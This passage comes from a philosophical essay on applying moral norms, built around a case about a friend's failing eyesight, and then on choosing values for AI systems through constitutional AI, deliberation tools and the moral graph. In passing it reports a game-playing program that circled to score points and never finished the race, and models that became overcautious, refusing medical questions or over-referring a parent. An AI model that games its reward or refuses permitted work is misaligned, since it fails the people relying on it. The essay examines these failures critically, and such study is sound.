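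The theory explains well why Irene can break a confidence without deciding that confidences are worthless. But she cannot give a complete description of the situation if it has to include the colour of the bus and the age of the tyres, so she must look for the *relevant* features. Günther does not mind which people notice first, the norms or the features. Still, someone who has overlooked both has nothing to start from, like the friend who laughed at the joke about the street lamps. So application discourse presupposes the kind of perception that the Aristotelians describe.

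Irene also cannot hold much of a discourse. She cannot ask the parents whether she should tell them about Walter without telling them about him. She can argue with Walter and consult an optician about an unnamed driver, but she will have to imagine most of the other participants.

### Alexy's reply

Robert Alexy, from whom Habermas took his rules for keeping force and inequality out of discourse, answered Günther in 1993. Moral Soriano presents his objection through the case of Ravic, the refugee doctor in Erich Maria Remarque's novel *Arc de Triomphe*. Ravic is living illegally in Paris when he finds a badly injured woman. If he helps her, the police may discover and deport him, and the Gestapo may then capture him. He concludes that one must help a badly injured person even at the risk of one's own safety. Günther would regard this as the outcome of fitting valid norms to a fully described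 situation. Alexy regards it as a new norm, because it follows neither from the duty to help the injured nor from the norm of protecting oneself. On his view, applying the existing norms therefore requires justifying a new one.

Irene's conclusion is in the same position. "Break this confidence to prevent this harm" does not follow logically from "keep confidences" and "prevent harm". If she is consistent, she must think that anyone in a relevantly similar situation should do the same. Her conclusion then affects everybody who confides in a friend or puts a child on a bus, and U was designed to test just these kinds of effects.

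Günther needs a standard for choosing between the norms without reopening the question of their validity. He rejects both fixed rankings of norms and Alexy's proposal to weigh principles, because he thinks both belong to justification. He relies on coherence instead. Moral Soriano argues that coherence cannot determine which features of a situation matter if it is purely formal, and that if Günther gives it enough content to do so, the participants are justifying norms again.

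The bus example supports her. Irene could say that confidences give way when children are in danger, or that the duty to prevent harm gives way when a friend's livelihood depends on her silence. Each is a consistent way to fit the two norms together. Irene prefers the first because she believes that we protect confidences mainly so that people can get help, and that a child's life matters more than a job. Both beliefs are substantive moral claims. The priest who would not reveal a confession even to save a life denies something very like the first belief, and showing him that Irene's norms are coherent will not change his mind.

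Alexy also finds an inconsistency in how Günther makes justification more realistic. Günther accepts that the participants have limited time and knowledge, but he still wants to admit everyone whose interests a norm might affect. Yet we often can't tell who these people are until a particular case arises. People discussing confidences in general would probably not have thought to invite the parents of children on Walter's route. Alexy concludes that the important distinction is between an ideal discourse and a real one, in which time, knowledge and participation are limited.

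Günther can concede that Irene has arrived at a new norm and still insist that she did not start from nothing, since she already knew that people suffer when secrets are unsafe and does not have to establish this again before Monday. If Walter's employer told her that confidences are mere sentimentality, he would be disputing the validity of a norm, whereas she wants to know what an accepted norm requires of her. These are different questions, and someone who confuses them may take every difficult case as a refutation of the norm. But they do not require two kinds of discourse with separate standards. People give moral reasons both for a general norm and for an exception to it, and the exception may become part of the norm, as it did when the participants discussed grave danger.

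Alexy's objection therefore damages Günther's claim that application has a logic of its own, but barely affects the validity of the two norms. It also makes Irene's conclusion more than a private matter between her and Walter. If it is a norm for everyone in her position, the parents or other bus drivers may later ask her to defend it.

### Wellmer on the object of the test

The German philosopher Albrecht Wellmer had raised a more basic objection in *Ethics and Dialogue* (1986). He thinks that people who face a moral question want to know whether a certain way of acting is right in a certain kind of situation. Most of them don't doubt, for example, that one should keep confidences. When they disagree, it is usually because they understand the situation differently, and the disagreement often disappears once they describe it in the same way. Under U, they would instead ask about the effects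 of everyone's observing a general norm, which he thinks is the wrong question. He prefers Kant's original question about maxims, as long as people ask whether *we* could want everybody to act like this in such situations.

This is often right as a description of moral disagreement. Suppose Walter's brother tells Irene to keep quiet. He may think that Walter has mild eye strain and sees well with his glasses on. If he sat on the bus one dark morning and watched Walter miss a red light, he would probably change his mind without changing any of his moral beliefs.

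It is less clear that U has the wrong object. "Irene should tell the transport manager, given what she knows" describes a way of acting in a situation. If we replace her name with the features that matter, it becomes a norm for anyone who learns that a driver is endangering his passengers and will not stop. The participants can test this norm by U like any other. Wellmer has a strong objection to a version of discourse ethics that examines only short rules, such as "keep confidences", but Habermas is not committed to that version.

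The reference to general observance raises a deeper problem. Wellmer points out that norms everyone could accept if everyone obeyed them may be the wrong norms for a world in which people do not. If all bus drivers reported their own failing eyesight, nobody would be in Irene's position, so U might seem to give her no guidance. A defender can answer that under U we need to assume general observance only of the norm under discussion. We can ask what would happen if all *friends* of such drivers spoke up, while assuming that some drivers will still conceal their condition.

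This answer does not cover every case. It fails for the norm that nobody may ever use force against another person. If everybody observed this norm, the results would be excellent, and an exception for self-defence would make no difference because there would be no attackers, but in the real world it makes a great difference. We need the exception when someone breaks the norm, and U tests the norm by supposing that everybody observes it. Wellmer has found a real fault in U, and application discourse can at most make up for it afterwards. One could also repair U by asking what would happen if *most* people observed a norm and some did not. The participants would then look at the effects in a world like ours, and could see why they need the exception.

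### Benhabib on what judgement involves

In the introduction to *Situating the Self*, Benhabib largely agrees with the critics that universalist theories have dealt badly with the variety of situations in which people have to act. She wants a universalism that is "contextually sensitive and not situation indifferent". Her account of judgement, in a later chapter on Arendt, is part of that project. She describes what people do when they judge well, but does not offer a procedure for applying norms to cases. She thinks her description is compatible with universal principles.

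Arendt's interest in judgement owed much to the trial of Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), she reports that he told police before the trial that he had lived by Kant's moral teaching. When a judge questioned him about this, he gave a roughly correct version of the categorical imperative. He knew a formula for universal morality, but she thought he could not think from anyone else's standpoint. To describe what he lacked, she turned to Kant's theory of taste. Kant distinguishes judgements that place a particular thing under a concept we already have from "reflective" judgements, in which we start with the thing and have to look for the concept. Irene judges reflectively when Walter hands her the menu, because nobody has yet told her what, if anything, this is a case of.

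According to Benhabib, a person making a moral judgement has to recognise that the situation is morally relevant. The friend who laughed and ordered soup failed to do this. Moral principles do not guarantee that people will notice such things, but universal respect can help them learn to. Someone who has learned to think of strangers' children as having the same claims as her own is more likely to notice when a situation calls for moral judgement.

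She also has to describe what she would be doing. If Irene telephones the transport manager, Walter may call it betraying him, a parent may call it protecting the children, and Irene might think of it as doing what Walter was too ashamed to do himself. All three descriptions could be true. Benhabib holds that a person's identity takes the form of a story, made up of what she has done and means to do and of how others understand her. Her actions are also understood as parts of a story, so it matters what happened before the call. If Irene had encouraged Walter to speak by swearing never to repeat what he said, calling would wrong him more seriously than if he had blurted it out over dinner.

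Finally, judgement includes interpreting intentions, Irene's own as well as other people's. Walter may have told her because he wanted sympathy, but he may also have hoped somebody would stop him. If so, telling the manager would violate his trust less. This reading is very convenient for Irene, so she has to be careful with it and should ask him. She should also ask herself whether she is acting out of concern for the children or still resents Walter for something he did years ago, although the children would be just as safe if she did the right thing out of resentment.

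Günther tells people to describe a situation completely. Benhabib adds an explanation of what describing it involves and why honest people do it differently. Her account also suggests why the two assess feminist criticism differently. Günther uses his distinction to defend Kohlberg's theory of moral development against Gilligan, who objected that it undervalues attention to relationships and circumstances. If such attention belongs to application, it doesn't threaten universal principles. Benhabib would agree about the principles, but she also wants people's particular histories to be part of the discussion about which norms are right.

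But descriptions like "betrayal" and "protection" already contain moral views. If Walter and the parents disagree about how to describe the telephone call, they are repeating the moral argument in other words. Benhabib can answer that enlarged thinking helps, because Irene can ask how the call would look to Walter and to a mother waiting at the bus stop. This will help her understand the choice better, but both descriptions may still be accurate. The call would break Walter's trust and protect the children, and she would still have to decide which matters more.

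### Validity and guidance

Neither Günther nor Benhabib removes the need for this last step. No procedure can guarantee that Irene has noticed everything relevant or given it the right weight, and Kant's regress shows that adding more rules would not help. But it does not follow that either of her norms is invalid. If she tells the manager, the norm of confidentiality still affects how she should do it. She ought to warn Walter beforehand, tell as few people as possible and leave out whatever the manager does not need to know. She also owes Walter an explanation, which she would not owe him if the norm had lapsed. A norm that still creates these obligations is valid, even though it is not enough to guide action on its own.

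Some failures in particular cases do count against a norm's validity. Günther says that when people cannot resolve a conflict in an application discourse, one of the norms may never have been acceptable to everyone, and they should reconsider its justification. Suppose Walter's company had a norm that its doctors must never report anything about a driver's health. A doctor who learned that a driver was going blind could treat this as an unfortunate exception. But she would eventually notice that the norm affects passengers mainly when a driver is unfit, and that it then always works against them. Since the norm endangers passengers regularly and not just through an unusual coincidence, they could reasonably refuse to accept the norm itself.

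The two kinds of failure have no sharp boundary, because people can disagree about which circumstances are typical. Friends seldom learn that a driver is going blind, but they quite often learn secrets that put somebody at risk. That is a reason to write an exception for grave danger into the norm of confidentiality, as the participants did, and the exception leaves less for Irene to work out alone. She would still have to decide whether Walter's promise to see an optician on Wednesday is good enough when the bus leaves on Monday. I do not think it is, and most parents would agree, but they would reach that view by thinking about Walter, the dark road and the two days in between.

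## Choosing whose values an AI system should serve

Irene might also describe Walter's eyesight to a chatbot and ask what she should do. Its advice would depend partly on how a company had trained it. Bad advice from a chatbot could mislead more people than bad advice from a friend, because people in many countries could ask it similar questions and get much the same answer. These people disagree about loyalty, danger and much else, so the company has to decide whose moral views the answers should reflect.

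Choosing whose values an AI system should serve is part of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act according to human values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguishes the technical task of building values into a system from the normative task of choosing them. Much of the later debate about which values to choose starts from his answer.

### Gabriel's case for fair principles

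Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, doubts that engineers can finish the technical task first and then load whatever values they like. Many systems learn by reinforcement, adjusting their behaviour to maximise a total numerical reward. This suits utilitarianism, which also aims to maximise a total. It is less clear how to make such a system respect a right that nobody may violate, however much others would gain. Letting a machine learn values from human behaviour does not avoid the choice, because somebody must decide whose behaviour to include and whether to leave out sociopaths. Even then, the data would show only what people do, which may be wrong.

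Gabriel then considers what an AI system should follow. Literal instructions are a poor guide. When researchers rewarded a program for its score in a boat-racing game, it went round in circles scoring points and never finished the race. Intentions are better, but people sometimes intend harm. A system could instead infer what people want from what they choose, but people also choose things out of addiction or spite, and those who have had few opportunities often learn to want little. Village daughters who had never expected land would have given a system no sign that they wanted it. A person's interests are a better guide to what is good for her, but stealing may also be in her interest. Gabriel concludes that AI should follow moral principles, which can leave people free to direct a system within limits.

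His argument about how to choose these principles has roughly four steps:

1. No moral theory we know of is likely to contain the whole truth about morality.
2. Even if someone found the true theory, they could not convince everybody of it, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value.
3. Building powerful AI on that theory would therefore impose it on people who reject it, and could let some people dominate others.
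4. So we should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can all regard as fair.

Gabriel uses Rawls's phrase "political not metaphysical" to describe the problem. People can accept the same principle for different reasons. One person might oppose torture because she thinks human life is sacred, and another because he thinks pain is bad. Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus.

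Step 4 follows only if it is wrong to impose values on people who reasonably reject them. Gabriel is open about this premise, saying that the theories he draws on start from the conviction that people are free and equal. The elder who believes in the ancestors could rightly reply that a chatbot that recommends equal inheritance imposes that conviction on him. Because some people reject fairness itself, fair principles can only reduce the number of people who have to live with values they reject.

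Gabriel suggests looking for principles that people already share, and his main candidate is human rights, which have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. People widely accept rights against violence, but they only rule out certain actions. Rights to food, housing and health care would give designers more guidance, but fewer people support them. Gabriel also discusses a 2019 survey of 84 AI ethics documents, which found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, though the writers often meant different things by these words. Companies produced the largest share of the documents, and few came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America.

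Another possibility is to ask which principles people would choose in Rawls's original position, where they would not even know their own moral beliefs. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off. But one person can carry out this thought experiment alone.

Finally, people could vote on principles or discuss them in public. Gabriel doubts that adding up preferences can settle the matter, partly because theorems going back to Kenneth Arrow show that any consistent rule for combining individual rankings violates some very mild conditions. He is more hopeful about civic discussion followed by a vote, which he says can give principles legitimacy because people have actively endorsed them as well as having reasons to accept them.

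Legitimacy is different from moral validity, and Gabriel does not claim that a vote provides both. He warns that whole societies have accepted serious injustices and that we may be making similar errors, so AI should not be tied too closely to present morality. This makes sense only if everyone could endorse a principle and still be wrong. He also holds that AI may need to resist an oppressive practice that most of a society supports. If the people of the mountain valley voted for an AI judge that sentenced thieves to branding, he could object without disputing the vote's legitimacy.

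Gabriel therefore needs some moral judgements that do not depend on the procedure. He can still avoid choosing a true moral theory, as he wanted, because someone can be sure that branding is wrong without knowing which theory explains why. But his approach helps less with a question such as assisted dying, where people disagree about which side is oppressing the other.

Even legitimacy is harder to obtain than the comparison with a vote suggests. Citizens can remove legislators who pass a bad fuel tax. If a company consults a thousand people in one country and sells its chatbot in a hundred others, most of the people affected had no vote and cannot remove those who made the decisions.

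### How companies write down values

Companies commonly shape a chatbot's behaviour by paying raters to say which of two answers is better. They train another model to predict the raters' choices, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well. The raters' moral views influence the result, but nobody can easily trace a particular answer back to those views.

A company can also write its principles down. In constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a language model compares possible answers using a short list of written principles, and the company uses these comparisons in training. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, first published its longer Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, in 2024 and has revised it several times since. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 explains the reasons behind its principles more fully than the earlier list did,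 and relies more on the model's judgement.

Publishing such a document lets outsiders read it and object, but the company's employees still write it. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, report that companies are uneasy about this role. Some have invited the public to help. Anthropic did so in a 2023 experiment, and OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme supported the work of Klingefjord and colleagues. In 2025 OpenAI also asked about a thousand people from various countries to judge possible answers, compared their judgements with the Model Spec, and changed some of its passages.

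In each case the company could decide whom to ask, what to ask them and what to do with their answers. This is a serious limitation by Benhabib's standard of a fair and open conversation, because participants should have the right to question the rules of the conversation, and a survey only lets them answer its questions.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI experiment gave participants more freedom than a survey usually does. About a thousand Americans used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. The software picks out statements supported by people who usually vote differently, which its designers call bridging. Anthropic made a constitution from the results and trained a model on it.

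People could raise their own concerns, which partly satisfied the rule that everyone may introduce any assertion. But they could not ask the author of a statement to defend it, or explain to someone who had voted against a statement why it mattered. They learned how many people agreed with them, which is useful, but had little chance to find out whether they were right.

Klingefjord and colleagues list some of the statements that emerged, including "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun". Nearly everyone can support the first because it leaves "the right thing" undefined. Two other statements were that AI should actively address historical injustices and that it should remain unbiased and state only proven facts. One person could vote for both without noticing that they might conflict when someone asks the chatbot about reparations for slavery.

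Klingefjord and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had a reason to choose weak examples. Still, a system that rewards broad support will tend to favour vague statements, because every detail gives somebody a reason to vote against them. To agree to a norm in the way the discourse principle (D) requires, people would need to know roughly what it demands and what will happen if they follow it. They can't agree in this way to a norm that tells a chatbot to do the right thing, because nobody can foresee its effects.

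### The Habermas Machine

Participants do more in the Habermas Machine, a system that Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a question. One language model drafts several statements for the whole group, and another predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft. The system uses these predictions to pick a draft. The members criticise it in writing, and the system uses their criticisms to produce a revised statement.

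*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarises the results of the evaluations, in which more than 5,700 people took part. More than 56 per cent of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less polarised afterwards. The statements also took account of dissenting views instead of only repeating the majority's.

This result is impressive evidence that a machine can draft a text that a divided group will like. But the 56 per cent were choosing between two texts, and someone can prefer the clearer statement while rejecting what it says. The remaining participants did not prefer the machine's version even as a text.

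The difference from D is larger than the name suggests. The second model predicts whether people will endorse a statement, whatever their motives. They might endorse it because it is well reasoned, because it flatters them or because they are tired and want to finish. D depends on which reasons everyone affected could accept, including people who never joined the group.

Suppose the villagers used the machine to discuss inheritance. It might generate the statement "families should treat all their children fairly when they pass on land, with respect for tradition". The daughters would endorse this because they think equal shares are fair, and the elder would endorse it because he thinks it fair to give land to sons and a dowry to daughters. The sons would still get the land, even though the statement would score very well.

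### Volpe's objection

Zaghouani also reports Volpe's 2025 objection to the machine's aim, which is that a system that optimises for consensus may conflict with deliberation, in which people should form and express their own views through communication. On Volpe's reading, Habermas never said that designers should organise deliberation to produce consensus, and instead placed consensus among the preconditions of the kind of discourse that ought to guide deliberation.

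This is compatible with Habermas's view that people who argue about a norm assume that they all want to reach agreement. A participant who wants agreement tries to convince the others and changes her own mind if they have better reasons, whereas a designer who optimises for agreement can get it by changing the wording. If the elder wants agreement as a participant does, he has to answer the daughters' complaint that they have nothing to live on. The machine can leave his answer out if the statement gets more agreement without it.

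Palomo Hernández, another critic whom Zaghouani discusses, adds that the choice of what to optimise, what data to train on and how to combine opinions already reflects a particular idea of what deliberation is for. Agreement is one possible aim. Reber (2025), who regards criticism as the driving force of deliberation, argues in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* that consensus is not the only kind of agreement, because people can also agree on what exactly divides them. A mediator who told the villagers that they disagreed about whether a dowry is a fair substitute for land would have helped them more than one who found a sentence everybody liked.

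A defender can reply that ordinary meetings are not very close to Habermas's ideal either, since confident people talk too much and a frightened woman may say nothing. With the machine, everyone can write at the same time, so somebody with a stammer has as much chance to contribute as anybody else. Participants are also asked to criticise the draft, so a daughter could object that the word "fairly" hides the disagreement, and the next draft might make it explicit. If people become less hostile once they see their view taken seriously in a statement, they may find it easier to argue afterwards.

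These points support using the machine to prepare a discussion. They don't show that its final statement is a valid norm, but a human mediator's statement would not be one either. Volpe's objection is strongest when someone treats the statement as settling the question, as a company would if it copied the statement straight into a chatbot's constitution.

### Measuring disagreement as well as agreement

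Zaghouani tries to keep the advantages while meeting the criticisms. He proposes that a system choose the statement *s* with the highest value of

α · Endorse(*s*) + β · Cov(*s*) + γ · Div(*s*) − δ · Era(*s*).

Endorse is the predicted support for the statement. Cov (coverage) measures how well the statement reflects each main group of opinions. Div (diversity) does the same for minority groups, giving more weight to opinions that are rare or important to participants. Era (erasure) penalises leaving out important criticisms. The four Greek letters are weights. If β, γ and δ are all zero, the system optimises for endorsement alone, which is Volpe's complaint.

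Each statement would include a line naming the unresolved conflicts. Participants could look up which contributions had influenced a clause, and the system would check this by rewriting the statement without a contribution to see whether the clause changed. Anyone who thought a clause misrepresented them could challenge it, up to about three times a round, with a higher limit for people from small groups. Nothing would count as the group's view until people had ratified it, and they could veto it.

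Benhabib would probably like this proposal better than the original machine, because people can contest how the system represents them. But it is a blueprint that nobody has yet shown to work. Its measures of coverage and diversity rely on text similarity. "Daughters should inherit land" and "daughters should not inherit land" use almost the same words, so the measures might count the daughters as represented when the system has contradicted them. Zaghouani recommends checking the measures against human judgement, which seems necessary.

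Choosing the weights also requires a moral decision. A group that cares mainly about peace will give more weight to endorsement, and one that remembers past injustice may give more to minority views. Zaghouani sensibly wants facilitators and participants' representatives to agree on acceptable ranges before they start, but somebody has to decide how much each representative's opinion about the weights should count. This is circular in the same way as the founding assembly's vote on whether its members are equal.

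### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues think that all these methods collect the wrong material. A slogan such as "abortion is murder" gives a chatbot little guidance on how to answer a particular frightened girl. They define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when making a choice and regards as part of living well, not merely as a means to something else. If I choose a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, I check that it is open and that we can talk intimately there, but only the intimacy reflects a value on this definition.

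Their method has two stages. A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 first interviews each participant about how an AI system should respond to a difficult message. If the participant answers with a slogan, the chatbot asks what good the rule protects, or when the participant last lived by it. It then writes a "values card", a short list of what the participant attends to, and the participant can edit it. For example, participants who first said that a girl should not have an abortion because the Bible forbids it might end with a card about helping her to consult mentors with more life experience.

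Participants then compare values. They read a story, also written by GPT-4, about someone who moves from one value to another in a particular context, and say whether that person has become wiser. If most of those asked say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one. These arrows form the moral graph. The researchers then find the wisest values for a context using PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. If people judge B wiser than A, and C wiser than B, support for B also counts towards C.

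Klingefjord and colleagues tested this on 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three messages, from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97 per cent produced a values card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, in which the judgements of which value was wiser led back to the first value.

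About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process, and the same share thought the moral graph was fair to their value, including people whose value had not come out on top. Three quarters gained respect for the other participants. The researchers also ran Polis discussions with similar samples, and the moral graph did better on every relevant question about legitimacy.

These figures show that people accepted the process, not that it was fair. Abbott's evidence of men ignoring women's information in meetings is a reason for caution, because satisfied participants may have overlooked somebody. But people here also judged whether the graph was fair to them after seeing where their own value stood in it, which is better evidence than a general question about satisfaction.

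In 60 of the interviews about abortion, the participant had had an abortion or considered one. These women most often expressed the value "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22 per cent of their conversations. As more participants' judgements came in, this value rose in the PageRank order, although it fell slightly in a simple count of votes. Nobody had told the other participants that these women were experts. This fits the epistemic reading of agreement, because people who have been in a situation know things about it that others can recognise once they hear them. But this is one value on one question, so the rise may be a coincidence.

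### What the moral graph leaves out

The stories raise a more serious doubt, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A participant who agrees that the person became wiser may be responding to how well the story is told. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the danger of bias from the model. A useful check would be to show other participants an equally good story in which someone moves in the opposite direction. If many of them also agreed that this person became wiser, the arrows would be much weaker evidence of which values are wiser.

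The researchers also tested whether the cards apply beyond the messages they came from. Participants chose cards from their own topic 38.2 per cent of the time and cards from other topics 38.3 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that the values carry over to new situations. But cards so general that they hardly distinguished advice about an abortion from advice about homework would also produce this result, and the cards' advantage was supposed to be that they were specific.

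Habermas would notice that values cards contain values and not norms, a distinction the researchers draw deliberately. Someone who says that abortion is murder makes a claim about what everyone owes to an unborn child. The interviewer turns this into a description of how to support a girl facing a hard decision. People then agree much more easily, partly because they have stopped discussing what divided them. In Habermas's terms, the conversation has moved from a moral question to an ethical one about what would be good for her.

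The researchers could reply that they asked how a chatbot should answer the girl, not whether abortion is permissible. That is a good reply, and a chatbot that began by accusing her of murder would help nobody. But the chatbot cannot always stay out of the argument. If she asks whether having an abortion would be wrong, it can explain both sides, refuse to judge, or give an opinion, and people who disagree about abortion will also disagree about which of these it should do.

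Participants never talked to one another, although 70 per cent said they had learned something about other people's values. They practised a limited form of Benhabib's reversibility of perspectives by following the change of mind of an imaginary person, who could not reply to them. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that they don't know how the method would work in Nigeria or China, and that it cannot resolve conflicts in which one side must lose power for the other to gain it. They had not yet trained a model on the graph, so the experiment could not show how such a model would behave.

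### Full-stack alignment

In December 2025 the three researchers and a large group of colleagues, including Gabriel, published *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that good values in a chatbot are not enough if the institutions around it have bad incentives. In their example, someone joins a social network because she wants meaningful connections, but the recommendation system records how long she scrolls, the company counts daily users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Even if everyone does what the level above them wants, she can still end up lonely. "Full-stack" alignment means aligning the institutions as well as the AI.

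They think that neither preferences nor plain text can carry people's values through all these levels. A record of preferences doesn't show whether someone is acting from love or addiction. Plain text leaves open what counts as a value, so slogans can be included too. They recommend "thick" models of value, whose structure shows what a value is, how it relates to others, or what would count as an improvement. They compare this structure to a grammar, which restricts how people can form sentences but not what they can say. The moral graph is one example. They say most of this work is still theoretical.

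The comparison with grammar somewhat understates the moral content of these requirements. Requiring a value to be part of living well, or a norm to be justifiable to everybody, is a moral decision that the elder might dispute. Edelman and colleagues are right that such structure leaves many disagreements open, but like Benhabib they would do better to defend their moral assumptions than to present them as purely formal.

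AI systems may soon act much faster than parliaments. A company's AI might obtain permits for a project that displaces thousands of people before any of them has heard of it. Edelman and colleagues' boldest proposal is for democracies to use AI representatives that draw on knowledge of people's values to negotiate on their behalf, working out what they would accept without polling them each time.

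Habermas's point about consent also applies to AI representatives. Even if one predicted my answer perfectly, I would not have agreed to leave my home. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, recall Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), in which a supercomputer interviews one voter and then decides who will govern the country. They argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedures people use to describe it. They would use AI summaries of public opinion to help people think about what they want, but warn against making those summaries binding.

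The danger that Edelman and colleagues describe is real, however, and a guiding ideal does not by itself prevent a harmful project. One compromise would be to let an AI representative object but not consent. If it predicted that residents would oppose a project, it could suspend the permit until they had time to discuss it themselves. A mistaken suspension would delay the company by some weeks, which is less serious than the loss of homes that mistaken consent might cause. But a company with an urgent and harmless project could fairly complain if suspensions became automatic.

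### A written principle and a take-home exam

Even if everybody accepted a company's principles, the model would still have to apply them. Edelman and colleagues give an example in which a model has been instructed to be helpful and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could be helpful in different senses by supplying the answers so that the student passes, by refusing so that the student learns more, or by explaining the ideas and leaving the student to write the answers.

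If the company added a rule against helping people cheat, the model would still have to work out what counts as cheating, because some teachers allow students to use AI and some students call any worksheet an exam. This is Kant's regress again. Edelman and colleagues describe how such additions can make matters worse. If a company adds "but be safe" after an accident, its model may start to refuse all medical questions. They also imagine an AI moderator that enforces a rule against slurs by banning members of a minority who use a hostile word about themselves with pride.

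The moral graph helps somewhat, because each arrow applies to a context, such as advising someone in distress. Klingefjord and colleagues illustrate this with a conversation in which a parent says that a child refuses to take Ritalin and hates how it makes him feel. A model that selects from a list of general principles picks one about not giving the impression of medical authority, and keeps referring the parent to the doctor. With the graph, a model can search for a value suited to each stage of the conversation, and a reader can see which one it used, so mistakes are easier to find. But the model first has to identify the context by generating a short description of the conversation and matching it to those in the graph. If it describes a desperate parent as someone who wants facts about a medicine, it will choose the wrong value.

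Irene might not ask the chatbot for moral advice. She might copy out Walter's joke about the haloes round the street lamps and ask for a witty reply. Unless the model connects the joke with his eyes and his job, if she has mentioned them, it will make the same mistake as the friend who laughed and ordered the soup, and write something funny. It will have followed its instruction to be helpful, and no principle about children's safety will have come into play.

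If Irene does ask what to do, the chatbot has only her description to go on when it decides between confidentiality and preventing harm. In an application discourse, others could correct that description. Walter could say that he has already arranged to see an optician, and a parent could say that her son crosses a busy road to reach the bus. A good chatbot would ask Irene how bad Walter's sight is and whether he drives in the dark, but it would still have only her side, and the parents will probably never find out that the conversation took place.

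A company can partly make up for this by studying what happens across many conversations. If its chatbot regularly tells people to keep secrets that put others in danger, the fault probably lies in the principle or the training, both of which the company can change. To find such faults, the company needs complaints from people like the parents as well as ratings from people like Irene, who may be satisfied with advice that spared her a difficult phone call.
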